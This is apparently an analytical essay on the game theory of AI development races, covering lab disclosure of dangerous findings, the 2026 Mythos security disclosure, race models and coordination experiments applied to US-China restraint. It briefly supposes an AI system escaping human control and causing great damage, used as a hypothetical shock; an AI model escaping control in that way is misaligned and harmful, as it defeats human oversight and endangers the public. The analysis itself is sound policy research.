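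Without any reward, warnings always reduce the risk of an accident in this model. A shares in the harm and pays for its own report, so it reports only when the protection is worth more than the danger from B's acceleration. This result can fail if a warning protects A's own users while the danger from B falls on outsiders. An unrewarded lab also reports very little. In a second equilibrium, no lab reports at all, because each expects B to treat any warning as proof of an advanced rival. Ding considers B's belief unreasonable, since labs that are not advanced have less to fear from reporting.

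Confidential reports work better than larger rewards. Suppose A can also warn a smaller group of defenders in secret, which gives two thirds of the protection. With a reward of 3.25 for either kind of report, a confidential one is worth 3.75 to A and a public one 4. An advanced lab will give up that 0.25 and report confidentially if B accelerates after more than about 8 per cent of public warnings. If B accelerated more often than that, only the less advanced labs would still warn in public, and B would have no reason to accelerate. B's rate of acceleration therefore falls from 61 to 8 per cent. Both kinds of lab now report nearly a third of their dangerous findings, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.159 points. Two thirds of the advanced labs' reports are still public.

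With the same numbers, if a law made labs publish every dangerous finding, B would accelerate each time and accident risk would rise by 0.2 points. If the law instead made labs report everything to the same defenders in confidence, and nothing leaked, risk would fall by 0.6 points.

### The April 2026 disclosure

Ding's main example is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced on 7 April that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. It described some flaws that software maintainers had already patched, such as a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.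 For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known in April without helping attackers in the meantime.

In Ding's model, B has to infer A's progress from the warning. Readers of Anthropic's warning could see some of the company's progress directly, because it included test scores that put Mythos Preview well ahead of Anthropic's next-best model. Anthropic had also been talking privately to US officials about the model's abilities. It argued publicly that these abilities gave the United States and its allies another reason to keep a "decisive lead in AI technology". A Chinese official could have learned from a single page that the danger was real, that an American company had made a large advance and that the company wanted America to stay ahead.

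A week later, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives vetted security workers easier access to its models, and introduced a version of GPT-5.4 for them. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the new model "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". Ding warns against treating this as an example of the acceleration in Ding's model. OpenAI had been running the programme since February, and nobody can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed its schedule. Giving defenders wider access is also not the same as doing riskier research. Ding has a better documented case of a lab reacting to a rival's progress, though no safety warning prompted it. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

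OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing", which is the suspicion that the early-warning model examines. Outsiders tested part of Anthropic's claim. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos did better than earlier models on the institute's own tests. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the institute also found that Mythos could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compared about fifteen sets of public test scores and concluded that Mythos was a major advance in exploiting flaws that had already been found. These checks make it hard to dismiss the warning as marketing, but they came from a friendly government and an American research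 group. A rival government would want checks from testers it trusted as much.

### A strong rival or a dangerous technology

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that any slowdown will require companies to share information openly (*Import AI 468*, 2026). He draws this lesson from Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms may race to disaster when they can't see each other stop. But openness about each side's strength can have different effects from openness about the technology's dangers.

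Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study the first kind. Two states are developing a powerful technology, and each starts with some level of research capability. Each then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its technology works without a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a state down, so its performance k is its capability minus s. State 1 wins with probability

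e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. If m is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning. If m is 6, it gives 95 per cent. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, so a higher η (eta) means greater enmity.

In a race so decisive that the better performer always wins, with η at 0.9, a state with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 53 per cent if it knows only its own capability. If both states' capabilities are public, it can choose complete safety and still win against a rival with a capability of 0.1. Against a rival at 0.55, it chooses 50 per cent. If the two are equal, both choose no safety and disaster is certain. Public knowledge of capabilities can therefore make a race between unequal states safer, but it makes a race between equals far more dangerous.

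Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the bad effect can outweigh the good one only when races are very decisive, enmity is high, and capabilities vary so widely that a state relying on private information can usually expect to win without taking much risk. In the case they plot, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a version of their paper, presents this as a limit on an earlier result by Armstrong and colleagues, who found public knowledge of capabilities more dangerous than private knowledge. States that don't know even their own capability never face more risk than states that know only their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would be worthwhile.

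The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief. The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 illustrates how openness can also drive a race. It showed the American public that a close rival had beaten them, and President Eisenhower revived a delayed satellite project. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to explain their model, but the cases concern how fast states built weapons and provide little evidence of what they gave up in safety.

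In this model, both states know exactly what chance of disaster each level of safety brings. In the restrain/race game, the danger is uncertain and the rivals' relative strength plays no part. A test result from an advanced model can provide evidence about both danger and relative strength, as in Ding's model. Learning that the danger is greater usually gives B a reason to hold back. Learning that A is strong may make B give up or try harder, depending on whether B thinks it can still catch up.

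News about danger alone can also backfire, through what Tan calls the "saviour premium". A warning from A could make B more eager to deploy first if B concluded that A was careless and that B's own engineers would do better.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a much stronger case for openness when labs share their capability findings. In an illustrative version of Gan's model, three racing labs get through rapid AI takeoff in 18 months, whereas a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead. Each would also bear all the danger that its own research added, and each would choose the slower pace without any agreement. Learning that a rival is level makes a race fiercer only while a lab can still gain a lead. But a government that expects AI to decide military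 power would be very reluctant to publish everything its labs discovered.

### From labs to governments

Ding's basic problem applies here too. If Washington proved that an American model was dangerous, Beijing would also learn something about American progress. How much it learned would depend on what its intelligence services already knew. If they knew the Americans were ahead, Beijing would learn only about the danger, which in Ding's model makes a rival less willing to accelerate. The motive for silence also depends on the race being close. If a lead is too large to overcome, news of it discourages the rival, so the leader has a reason to share the evidence.

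However, a government's reasons for speaking differ from those of the lab in Ding's model. The lab warns because defenders can act on the warning, but when the danger is loss of control, defenders may have nothing to patch. A lab in the model would never report if doing so brought neither protection nor reward. A government may also want its rival to hold back so that it can safely hold back too, a motive the model leaves out because A's own pace is fixed. With software flaws, a government may even prefer that its rival not hear of them, so that it can use the flaws against the rival's systems.

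Confidential channels help labs because they bypass the rival, but they help governments less. If Washington shares its evidence only with its own agencies and allies, Beijing does not speed up, but it has no new reason to restrain itself either, and the threshold for restraint does not change. To make joint restraint easier, Washington has to tell Beijing, which also hints at its own progress. The incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 would keep a warning from the public and from other companies, but not from the other government.

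Someone also has to administer rewards and compulsory reports. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold confidential records of labs' tests, including those they choose not to publish. A government can arrange something similar for its own companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that leading American companies accepted independent audits in September, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it does nothing to slow the companies down. The accord also doesn't cover China, and there is no authority above both governments to audit what they withhold.

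Governments could still make their warnings easier to believe. A government could publish a hash of its test plans before running the tests, as Anthropic did with its unpatched flaws, and reveal the plans along with the results. Its rival could then check whether it had left out reassuring results, but this would fail if the government also ran tests it never registered. A government could also let its rival run the test on the rival's own models, without showing how it had built its own. That would come close to the early-warning paper's condition for credibility, but only if the rival's models were advanced enough to show the danger. The rival would then also learn that it had nearly caught up, which is when Emery-Xu and colleagues expect both sides in a decisive race to cut safety most.

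## Do people in experiments behave as the theory predicts?

The governments in these models reason through as many rounds as the argument requires. Economists have paid students to play similar games to test whether people make the choices this reasoning leads to. The students mostly saw neutral labels for their options, such as A and B. Here, "restraint" means the option that pays off only if others choose it too, and "racing" means the safer option.

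### Groups of fifteen

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared private with public information in a game much like the coalition for restraint. They recruited 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who played in groups of 15 for 16 rounds, made ten decisions in each round, and earned about €14 to €22. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), an earlier and longer version of the paper, gives these details.

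For each decision, a computer drew a number Y, which corresponds to the danger level and ranged from 10 to 90. Racing paid a fixed 20 points in one half of the session and 50 in the other. Restraint paid Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The number required fell as Y rose. In the harder version, restraint needed 13 of the 15 students when Y was 30 and 8 when Y was 50. In the easier version, it needed 8 and 5 at those same values. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions. In the other 12, each student saw a private reading of Y that could be up to 10 points too high or too low.

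About 92 per cent of first-time players' strategies fitted a sensible threshold, with no significant difference between private and public information. About 11 of the 15 students behaved this way in the first round, and at least 13 did in the last four rounds. A threshold is also the best reply to people who choose at random, so these results don't show that the players had worked through the elimination argument.

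The average thresholds in the last four rounds of each half were:

| Version | Payoff from racing | Best threshold for the group | Predicted with private readings | Observed with private readings | Observed with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 20 | 20 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| Harder | 20 | 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| Easier | 50 | 50 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| Harder | 50 | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

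With private readings, the thresholds were close to the prediction when racing paid 20 and well below it when racing paid 50. Thresholds below the prediction are closer to the best one for the group, so the students restrained more than the theory predicts. The theory was more accurate about the direction of changes. When restraint needed more players, the thresholds with private readings rose, as predicted, although the best threshold for the group stayed the same.

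Groups with public information ended up fairly close together, even though theory allows them any threshold from the payoff for racing up to 76 in the harder version. When racing paid 20, the level of Y at which restraint began to succeed ranged from about 33 to 48 across these groups, and from 38 to 50 across groups with private readings. Heinemann and colleagues conclude that behaviour was about equally predictable either way. Public information lowered the level of Y at which restraint succeeded by about 2.5 points on average.

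Choices in the public sessions fit quite well with a simple rule in which each player assumes that each of the others will restrain with a probability of two thirds, then chooses whatever pays best. The researchers picked that figure after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

Even these fairly trusting groups never settled on a threshold that needed more than 12 of the 15 players. In earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, groups of 14 to 16 in which everyone had to cooperate never did better than the safest outcome, while pairs reached the best one. This agrees with the theoretical result that larger groups find it harder to reach an agreement that a single defector can ruin.

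### Learning to race

Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, studied pairs of students in Barcelona. They ran 11 sessions of 16 students, with 50 rounds each and a randomly chosen partner in every round. In their main game, each student earned 80 if both restrained, and a student who restrained alone earned 0. A student who raced earned X whatever the partner did, where X was 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, so a lower X corresponds to a higher danger level. Each student saw one of five signals that narrowed X down to two or three values.

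Racing is dominant when X is 90. Restraint is never dominant, so the elimination works from one end only, and after four rounds racing is the only choice left at every signal. Cabrales and colleagues kept the number of rounds small to make the reasoning as easy as they could.

The students reached the predicted outcome, but only after about 30 rounds. When they received the signal most favourable to restraint, they restrained a third of the time over the whole session and only 12 per cent of the time at the end. Their written comments gave no sign that they had eliminated strategies one by one. They seem to have stopped restraining because they kept getting zero.

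A second version tests that explanation. In the first version, with X at 50, a student who restrained alone got 50 less than by racing, and one who raced against a restrained partner got 30 less than by restraining. The second version cut these losses to 20 and 12. Their ratio is the same, so a student still needs to think the partner at least 62.5 per cent likely to restrain before restraint is worthwhile, and the theory still predicts racing at every signal. But after the most favourable signal, students now restrained 73 per cent of the time. Only four of the eight groups ended up racing at that signal. Two always restrained, and in the other two restraint stayed at 60 and 66 per cent.

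In the theory only the ratio of the two losses matters, but in the laboratory their size mattered too, because students who lost less from a mistake learned less from it.

Knowing X exactly also affected how often students restrained. When both students in a pair in the main game knew that X was 50, they restrained 62 per cent of the time over the whole session, nearly twice as often as students with the most favourable private signal.

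### Does better evidence make people more cautious?

Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, varied the accuracy of the private readings (σ in the restrain/race game). Their 202 students at New York University played 50 rounds with the same partner and earned about $30 each. Restraint cost 18 points. A student who restrained received θ if θ was at least 100, or if θ was above 0 and the partner also restrained. Racing paid 0. The computer drew θ from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50.

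Joint restraint is worthwhile whenever θ is above 18. In theory, the threshold students use should approach the risk-dominant threshold of 36 as their readings become more accurate. With poor readings it should be lower, because students should then rely more on their prior knowledge that θ averages 50, which makes restraint look attractive.

| Typical error σ | Predicted threshold | Observed | Observed when students also reported their beliefs |
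|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several possible | 22.1 | not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

About 93 per cent of the students with private readings used thresholds, but greater accuracy moved the thresholds in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Students with accurate readings restrained at lower values of θ than those with poor readings. As the readings became very accurate, the thresholds moved towards the best one instead of the risk-dominant one. More than three quarters of the students who knew θ exactly used the best threshold, 18.

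The reported beliefs suggest why. The students estimated θ well, at least when the readings were reasonably accurate. But they thought their partners were more likely to show restraint than the theory implies when readings were accurate, and less likely when readings were poor. These beliefs were close to what the partners did, so the students' optimism when readings were accurate was self-fulfilling. With a σ of 1, students earned about 34.5 points a round, compared with the 23.6 they could have expected if both had followed the theory.

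Szkup and Trevino found similarly low thresholds when participants changed partners every round, which suggests that trust built up over 50 rounds with one partner doesn't explain them. Several standard models of imperfect reasoning didn't fit the results either, mostly because, like the theory, they predict that behaviour approaches the risk-dominant threshold as the evidence improves.

A student with a σ of 1 and a threshold of 27.6 restrained only if about 65 per cent sure that the partner would too (18 divided by 27.6). In the restrain/race table, a government that was 65 per cent sure of its rival's restraint would restrain at danger levels above about 0.35, rather than 0.5. Two such governments with accurate readings of 0.4 would therefore restrain, although the theory predicts that they would race.

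That seems to conflict with the results of Cabrales and colleagues, whose students learned to race when restraint required a similar amount of trust. But those students received much cruder signals, and Szkup and Trevino's students were pessimistic when their evidence was poor. The difference in signal quality could explain both results, though the games differ in other ways and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

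### What people do with private and public evidence

In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino let students pay for more accurate information. Those who chose more accuracy again had lower thresholds than the theory predicts, and those who chose less had higher ones. The better-informed students also behaved more consistently. Some of the difference may come from the kind of student who pays for accuracy, rather than from the accuracy itself.

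Their more recent experiment, *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (2025), compares this game with a similar decision that each student makes alone. Students bought too much information in both settings, but they gave their private information too much weight only when they had to think about another player. A government that did the same would give too little weight to evidence it shared with its rival, which would weaken the effect of public reports.

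Other experiments suggest the opposite. Cabrales and colleagues report that Cornand added a public signal to Heinemann and colleagues' game and found that players relied on it more than on their private signal. Fehr and Heinemann used random signals unrelated to the payoffs. When such a signal was public and easy to notice, players coordinated on it. Closely correlated private signals sometimes had the same effect, although in theory nobody should follow them. An announcement by two governments might therefore change what they do even if neither learned anything new about the danger from it.

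### A tipping point that nobody can locate

Climate researchers have studied a different kind of uncertainty. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment in which 500 students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 10 chips that cost €0.10 each and up to 10 that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

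One fifth of the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only a range centred on 150, within which every value was equally likely. Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

| Chips required | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
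| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp change when the range became wider than about 16 chips. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip cuts the risk of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50, so each student gains by contributing as long as the others do. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75, so each student does better by leaving the expensive chips to others, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

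All ten students in this experiment knew the same range and knew that the others knew it, so nobody had private evidence. Cooperation failed because no single contribution changed the risk much, and it would have failed even if each student had been sure that the others would contribute.

In the restrain/race game, by contrast, the obstacle is doubt about the rival's evidence. Uncertainty that both governments share does no harm, because the table has no tipping point for it to obscure. If both governments know only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, each expects 0.4, and joint restraint and a joint race are both still equilibria.

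The remedies differ too. Narrowing the range in which the threshold could lie, for everyone, can turn Barrett and Dannenberg's prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. In the global game, more accurate private tests don't restore the second equilibrium, at least in theory. AI could involve both problems. People might lose control of AI beyond some level of capability that nobody can locate, so each government may think one more step adds little to the risk. Each may also have secret test results.

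In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a public warning could help a group that had started out uncertain avoid a collective loss. In Western Australia, 240 participants played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each began with $40 and could put up to $4 a round into a common account. If the account ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

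Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In round six, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, or between $108 and $132. Learning the wider range didn't help, while learning the narrower one increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, but not reliably. The experiment again confirmed that groups did worse with an uncertain threshold than with a known one.

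Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tavoni and others in which everyone knew the threshold. In the early rounds, three rich players had contributed nothing while three poor ones had paid the maximum. Players who could exchange pledges were much more likely to avoid the loss, because the rich players could signal that they would make up the difference. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could all make pledges, but most broke them when the threshold was very uncertain. Talk seems to help when people want to contribute as long as others do, and much less when each would rather let others contribute instead.

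### An AI race in the laboratory

Two experiments from 2026 test whether players choose safe or unsafe AI development. Neither is a global game, because the players know the risk and nobody receives private evidence about it.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to run two competing companies, and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a winner could lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of that loss was the share of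 rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

As planned, Fernández Domingos and Han compared the 60 and 90 per cent versions, and they found no significant difference in how often people chose unsafe development. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

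The payoffs may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. A player who was unsafe in one round out of nine would win the whole prize against a rival that was always safe. Even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent, that player would have only a 10 per cent chance of losing the prize.

The clearest patterns came from analyses that the researchers had not planned. In one, among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who were behind were also more inclined to play unsafe than players who were ahead, although the evidence was weaker. These are correlations, and earlier rounds could have affected both players' choices.

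The rival's move mattered here as it does in a stag hunt, but people may have copied it for other reasons, such as to retaliate. The danger also differed from loss of control, because only the winner could suffer the setback and a company's unsafe choices put nobody else at risk.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and added versions with three to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they checked whether the models understood the game. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of who was ahead or miscalculate what a choice was worth. Supplying the correct arithmetic or relabeling the answers could change a model's later choices, even though the rules stayed the same.

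The seven models had no common strategy. Some chose unsafe development about equally often but reacted differently to their rivals or to falling behind. Adding players had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models, prompts and settings they tested and don't treat language models as substitutes for people. If changing a label can change a model's choice, simulations with language models are weak evidence about what governments would do.

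### From students to governments

Experiments with students playing for a few euros can show whether people tend to reason as a theory requires. If people can't find an equilibrium in a simple game with clear rules, we have little reason to assume that officials will find it in a far messier one. The experiments are much less useful for predicting the danger level at which a government would hold back. Szkup and Trevino make no claim about how often people would coordinate outside the laboratory. They say this might depend on the number of players, their culture and their experience. Even among the students Heinemann and colleagues studied, thresholds differed somewhat between Frankfurt and Barcelona when information was private.

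Dannenberg defends the comparison with governments on narrower grounds. In *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed*, from the research network EfD, she says that climate negotiations are more complex than the game but that "the basic incentive problem" is the same. Her argument is fair for Barrett and Dannenberg's result, which depends mainly on whether one more contribution is worth its cost. It is weaker for experiments on global games, where the result depends on what players expect of one another.

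American and Chinese officials may not share the optimism that led students to restrain more than the theory predicts. The officials have spent years planning for each other's hostility, whereas students have little reason to think that an anonymous fellow student wishes them harm. The officials also have poor evidence about AI, and the students in Szkup and Trevino's experiment became pessimistic when their evidence was poor.

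The effects of experience and stakes are harder to judge. The students in Cabrales and colleagues' experiment began to behave as predicted only after dozens of rounds, and did so reliably only when mistakes were expensive enough. A government's mistakes would be far more serious, but it wouldn't have 30 rounds to learn from them. It might work the problem out in advance with professional strategists, or it might simply repeat what it did in earlier rivalries.

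A closer test would give each player in Fernández Domingos and Han's race a private, imperfect reading of the risk and make an accident harm both players. Both students and experienced negotiators could take part. Choices in the first round would matter most, since governments may get only one chance.

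## Does the single outcome survive time, learning and other kinds of doubt?

Governments have only one chance in the restrain/race game. Real governments could try to agree on restraint, fail, and try again years later with better evidence. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, found that a series of attempts can have many possible outcomes even when a single attempt would have only one.

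### Trying again after a failure

In the model of Angeletos and colleagues, players repeatedly decide whether to act against a status quo, which falls if enough of them act at once. While it survives, they collect more private evidence. Angeletos and colleagues had currency crises and revolutions in mind, but the payoffs match those of the coalition for restraint, with racing as the status quo. As before, the coalition needs a share of at least 1 − θ of governments, and each member gives up 0.3 to join and gains 1 if the coalition holds.

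Suppose every government initially thinks that θ is about 0, give or take 0.5, and its first tests have a typical error of 0.2. By the model's formulas, the first attempt succeeds if θ is above about 0.405. If it fails, all the governments learn that θ is lower than that, and each knows that the others have learned it too. They therefore know that the coalition needs at least 59.5 per cent of governments to succeed. No government would now join alone, however alarming its own tests are. The elimination argument for restraint starts from governments that would join alone, so it no longer applies, and one equilibrium is for nobody to join ever again.

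Better evidence can also make a second attempt possible. As its tests accumulate, a government relies less on its original belief that the danger was low, and the failure of the first attempt discourages it less. In the example, a second attempt is impossible until the combined error of each government's tests falls below about 0.045. Once the error falls to 0.02, governments can either stay out or make a second attempt that succeeds if θ is above about 0.31. There is also a fragile equilibrium between these two. If θ is 0.35, the first attempt fails, and a later one might succeed or might never take place.

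This depends on what the governments believed at the start. If they had expected a danger level above about 0.25, the first attempt would have succeeded wherever a later one could, so nobody would try again.

Angeletos and colleagues deny that "anything goes" in their model. In the example, a coalition never forms if θ is below 0.3, however many times governments try, although one could form at any θ above 0 if θ were common knowledge. Governments can therefore restrain only if the danger is high enough, but the danger level doesn't determine when they do.

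A single outcome can also return if the danger changes between attempts and nobody observes the change exactly. A past failure then no longer proves that the coalition needs 59.5 per cent of governments today. A government whose tests are alarming enough may join regardless of what it expects the others to do, which restarts the elimination. Angeletos and colleagues show that one outcome remains if private evidence is precise enough, but that several can survive at moderate precision if the changes are small. The danger from AI probably changes a lot from year to year as systems improve. Failed talks in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of what a coalition would need in 2028, so past failures may matter less as a source of multiple outcomes for AI than for a currency with the same defender throughout.

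### Waiting to join

Governments could also put off joining until they know more. *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (Dasgupta, 2001) gives players two chances to join a project that succeeds under the coalition's rule. Those who join late gain less, but they first see a noisy signal of how many joined early. If the noise is small enough, there is still only one equilibrium in threshold strategies, and success is more likely than when everyone has to choose at the same time. In *Coordination and delay in global games* (Dasgupta, 2007), players who wait get accurate private evidence instead, and the option to wait also makes coordination failures rarer.

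A new calculation for the coalition shows why. Suppose joining late reduces a member's gain by 0.2, and late evidence is far more precise than early evidence. A government that waits will nearly always learn whether the coalition will hold, so it avoids the risk of losing 0.3 but gives up 0.2 if the coalition holds. Joining early is therefore better than waiting only if the coalition is at least 60 per cent likely to hold.

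At the danger level where the coalition only just holds, 40 per cent of governments have signals that strong, and the other 60 per cent wait. Even precise evidence leaves those who wait unsure at exactly this level, but they now need only a 37.5 per cent chance of success to join, and 62.5 per cent of them do. Total membership is 77.5 per cent, which is enough if θ is at least 0.225, compared with 0.3 without the option to wait.

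The improvement disappears if waiting carries no penalty, because everyone then waits. It also disappears if the penalty is 0.7, because nobody then gains by joining late. A penalty of 0.35 is best for the coalition and lowers the cutoff to about 0.21.

The gain can be much larger with many rounds. *Dynamic coordination with individual learning* (Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart, 2012) finds that players who learn privately over a long enough game take part whenever doing so is not dominated, provided that joining at different times doesn't reduce their payoffs much. An earlier version of the paper contrasts this with the risk-dominant outcome of the usual one-shot game. For two governments, the long-game result would mean restraint at danger levels well below 1/2.

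But *The effect of options on coordination* separates two options that these models combine. Being able to wait longer for others to act helps players coordinate, while being able to delay one's own action makes coordination harder. Very patient players can end up with almost nothing even when the gains from cooperation would be enormous. If the two options give players about the same leeway, the risk-dominant outcome returns. Dasgupta concedes that a single equilibrium does not, in general, survive once players learn from one another's choices.

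Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2020) argue in *Coordination via Delay* that a player who could take the safer option at once but waits is signalling an intention to cooperate later. A government that paused before a large training run might send such a signal, if its rival could see the pause.

These models fit AI imperfectly because they assume that players can't undo joining. A government can leave a coalition for restraint fairly easily, but knowledge of how to build a dangerous system is hard to erase. If governments race while they wait to join, the danger may grow before they do.

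### Why a sudden shock may work where a gradual one fails

If a government can learn over time, the speed at which bad news arrives may matter. In *Crises*, Morris and Yildiz (2019) study a game with many players whose payoffs have the same form as the restrain/race table. They find that two groups facing the same danger can behave differently because the danger rose gradually for one and suddenly for the other.

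In one of their examples, with numbers added, each government expects a certain level of danger and then gets a private reading with an error of at most 0.05. If the reading is within 0.05 of what it expected, the government thinks it 80 per cent likely that nothing has changed. If the gap is larger, the danger must have changed, possibly by any amount.

Suppose governments have been racing while the danger rose slowly. They now expect a danger of 0.62, and one of them gets a reading of 0.65. It attributes most of the difference to error in its own reading, so it has no reason to think that others saw anything alarming. If the others restrain only at readings above 0.67, it expects only about 6 per cent of them to hold back. It would need to expect 35 per cent to do so before restraining itself, so it races. Racing can continue until the expected danger passes 0.85.

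Now suppose governments expected 0.4 and the danger jumps, so that the same government again reads 0.65. It knows that its own error can't explain the surprise, and it has no idea whether its reading is higher or lower than the others'. If everyone used a threshold of 0.67, a government at that threshold would expect half the others to restrain. It needs only 33 per cent of them, so it would restrain at somewhat lower readings too. The threshold therefore keeps falling until it reaches 0.5, and the government that reads 0.65 has to restrain.

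A shock can force a change only towards the risk-dominant choice, so a jump from 0.2 to 0.45 would leave governments racing. Morris and Yildiz also simulate the opposite case, in which conditions worsen from 0.5 to 0.35 for people who have been cooperating. Cooperation survives a gradual fall but collapses after a sudden one. Both simulations assume that people keep doing what they did before as long as that remains a reasonable choice.

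This result depends on how people explain a large surprise. Morris and Yildiz assume that changes in the common situation have "fat tails", meaning extreme changes are much likelier than under a normal curve, while individual errors do not. People who don't know how large such changes can be will have beliefs of this kind. If both the changes and the errors followed normal curves, a government would always attribute the same share of a surprise to its own error. A very alarming reading would then lead it to expect other governments to have much less alarming readings, and the forced change would disappear.

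In Morris and Yildiz's explanation, a large shock forces people to change their behaviour by making them less sure how their own view compares with other people's. Many other accounts of crises hold that a dramatic event changes behaviour because everyone sees everyone else react to it, but Morris and Yildiz doubt that people understand one another better after a large shock.

Applying this to AI is an inference, since Morris and Yildiz write about economies. Suppose an AI system escaped control and did great damage before people stopped it, and the accident raised two governments' readings from about 0.4 to 0.65. They might stop racing, although a series of small incidents adding up to the same danger might not have stopped them. Each would need private evidence about what the accident meant, such as its own investigators' findings. If all the evidence were public, restraint and racing could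 both remain possible. If each government blamed the accident on the other's carelessness, it might not change its view of its own systems.

The timing of reassuring evidence might also matter. If governments were restraining at an expected danger of 0.7, a sudden drop to 0.45 would start a race, while a gradual decline to the same level might not. This doesn't justify saving up warnings to release all at once, because the governments would keep racing in the meantime.

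### Choosing what to find out

In practice, governments decide what to test, rather than just receiving evidence as assumed so far. The economist Ming Yang showed in 2015 that this choice can make several outcomes possible again.

Suppose both governments can order a test that shows almost perfectly whether θ is above 0.4, but shows nothing else. If B restrains exactly when θ is above 0.4, A needs to know nothing more, so it orders the same test and follows the same rule. The same would be true of a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7. Each government tests the threshold it expects the other to test. In Yang's model, the cost of evidence depends on how much uncertainty it removes overall. Telling 0.399 from 0.401 can therefore cost little, and if evidence costs little enough, several such rules are equilibria.

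Stephen Morris and Yang found in 2022 that a single outcome returns if no government can perfectly distinguish danger levels that are arbitrarily close together. Each government's chance of restraining must then rise gradually over some range of θ, however narrow, instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

Suppose both governments' chances rise in this way around 0.4, and A considers shifting its rule slightly towards lower danger. A would then restrain more often over the range where its chance is rising. B's chance rises from 0 to 1 over the same range, so A would face a rival that restrains half the time on average. At this danger level, A needs B to restrain 60 per cent of the time for restraint to be worthwhile, so it does better to shift its rule towards higher danger. That remains true until the rule reaches 1/2. If the rule at 0.4 were perfectly sharp, A would not gain from a shift in either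 direction, because B would be certain to restrain just above 0.4 and certain to race just below it.

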